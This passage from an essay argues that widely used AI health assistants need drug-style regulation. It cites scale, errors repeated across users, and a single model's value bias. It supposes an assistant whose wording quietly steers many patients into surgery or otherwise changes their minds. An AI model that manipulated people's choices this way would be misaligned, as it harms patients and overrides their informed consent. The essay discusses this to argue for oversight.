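Competence alone does not determine what an assistant may try to do. Even a brilliant surgeon needs the patient's consent and must disclose any financial stake in the operation. Tests can show that an assistant can identify the safer option, but the public would also need some assurance about what its owner uses that ability for.

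### One adviser for millions

A doctor who gives bad advice can harm only the patients she sees. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If 1 in 100,000 of them received dangerous advice, that would be 3,000 people a week, more than many family doctors have as patients. A small improvement in the advice could also help more people than a doctor meets in a lifetime.

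Scale also makes mistakes harder to catch through second opinions. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who trained elsewhere and may reason differently. If she asks the same chatbot again, or her new doctor consults the same model, she may get the same error. Doctors also differ in their values. Some lean towards aggressive treatment and others towards comfort, so their leanings partly cancel out across a population, whereas a single model with a slight bias towards longer life would push all its users the same way.

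Malpractice law is poorly suited to harm caused by an assistant's wording. Suppose the wording led 1% of a million patients, or 10,000 people, to choose surgery they would otherwise have declined. Hardly any of them could prove that the wording had changed their decision, and most would have no reason to suspect it. A doctor with the same habit would affect too few patients for anyone to measure the effect, but a regulator could detect the assistant's effect by comparing versions of the assistant, if it had access to the system and to records of what users chose.

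In terms of accountability, a widely used AI health assistant is more like a drug than a doctor. Regulators require companies to run trials before they sell a new drug and to report its side effects afterwards, because a rare harm matters when millions of people take the same product. They require nothing similar for how an individual doctor talks to patients. An assistant that tries to change patients' minds does so through conversation, as a doctor does, but it can reach as many people as a drug.
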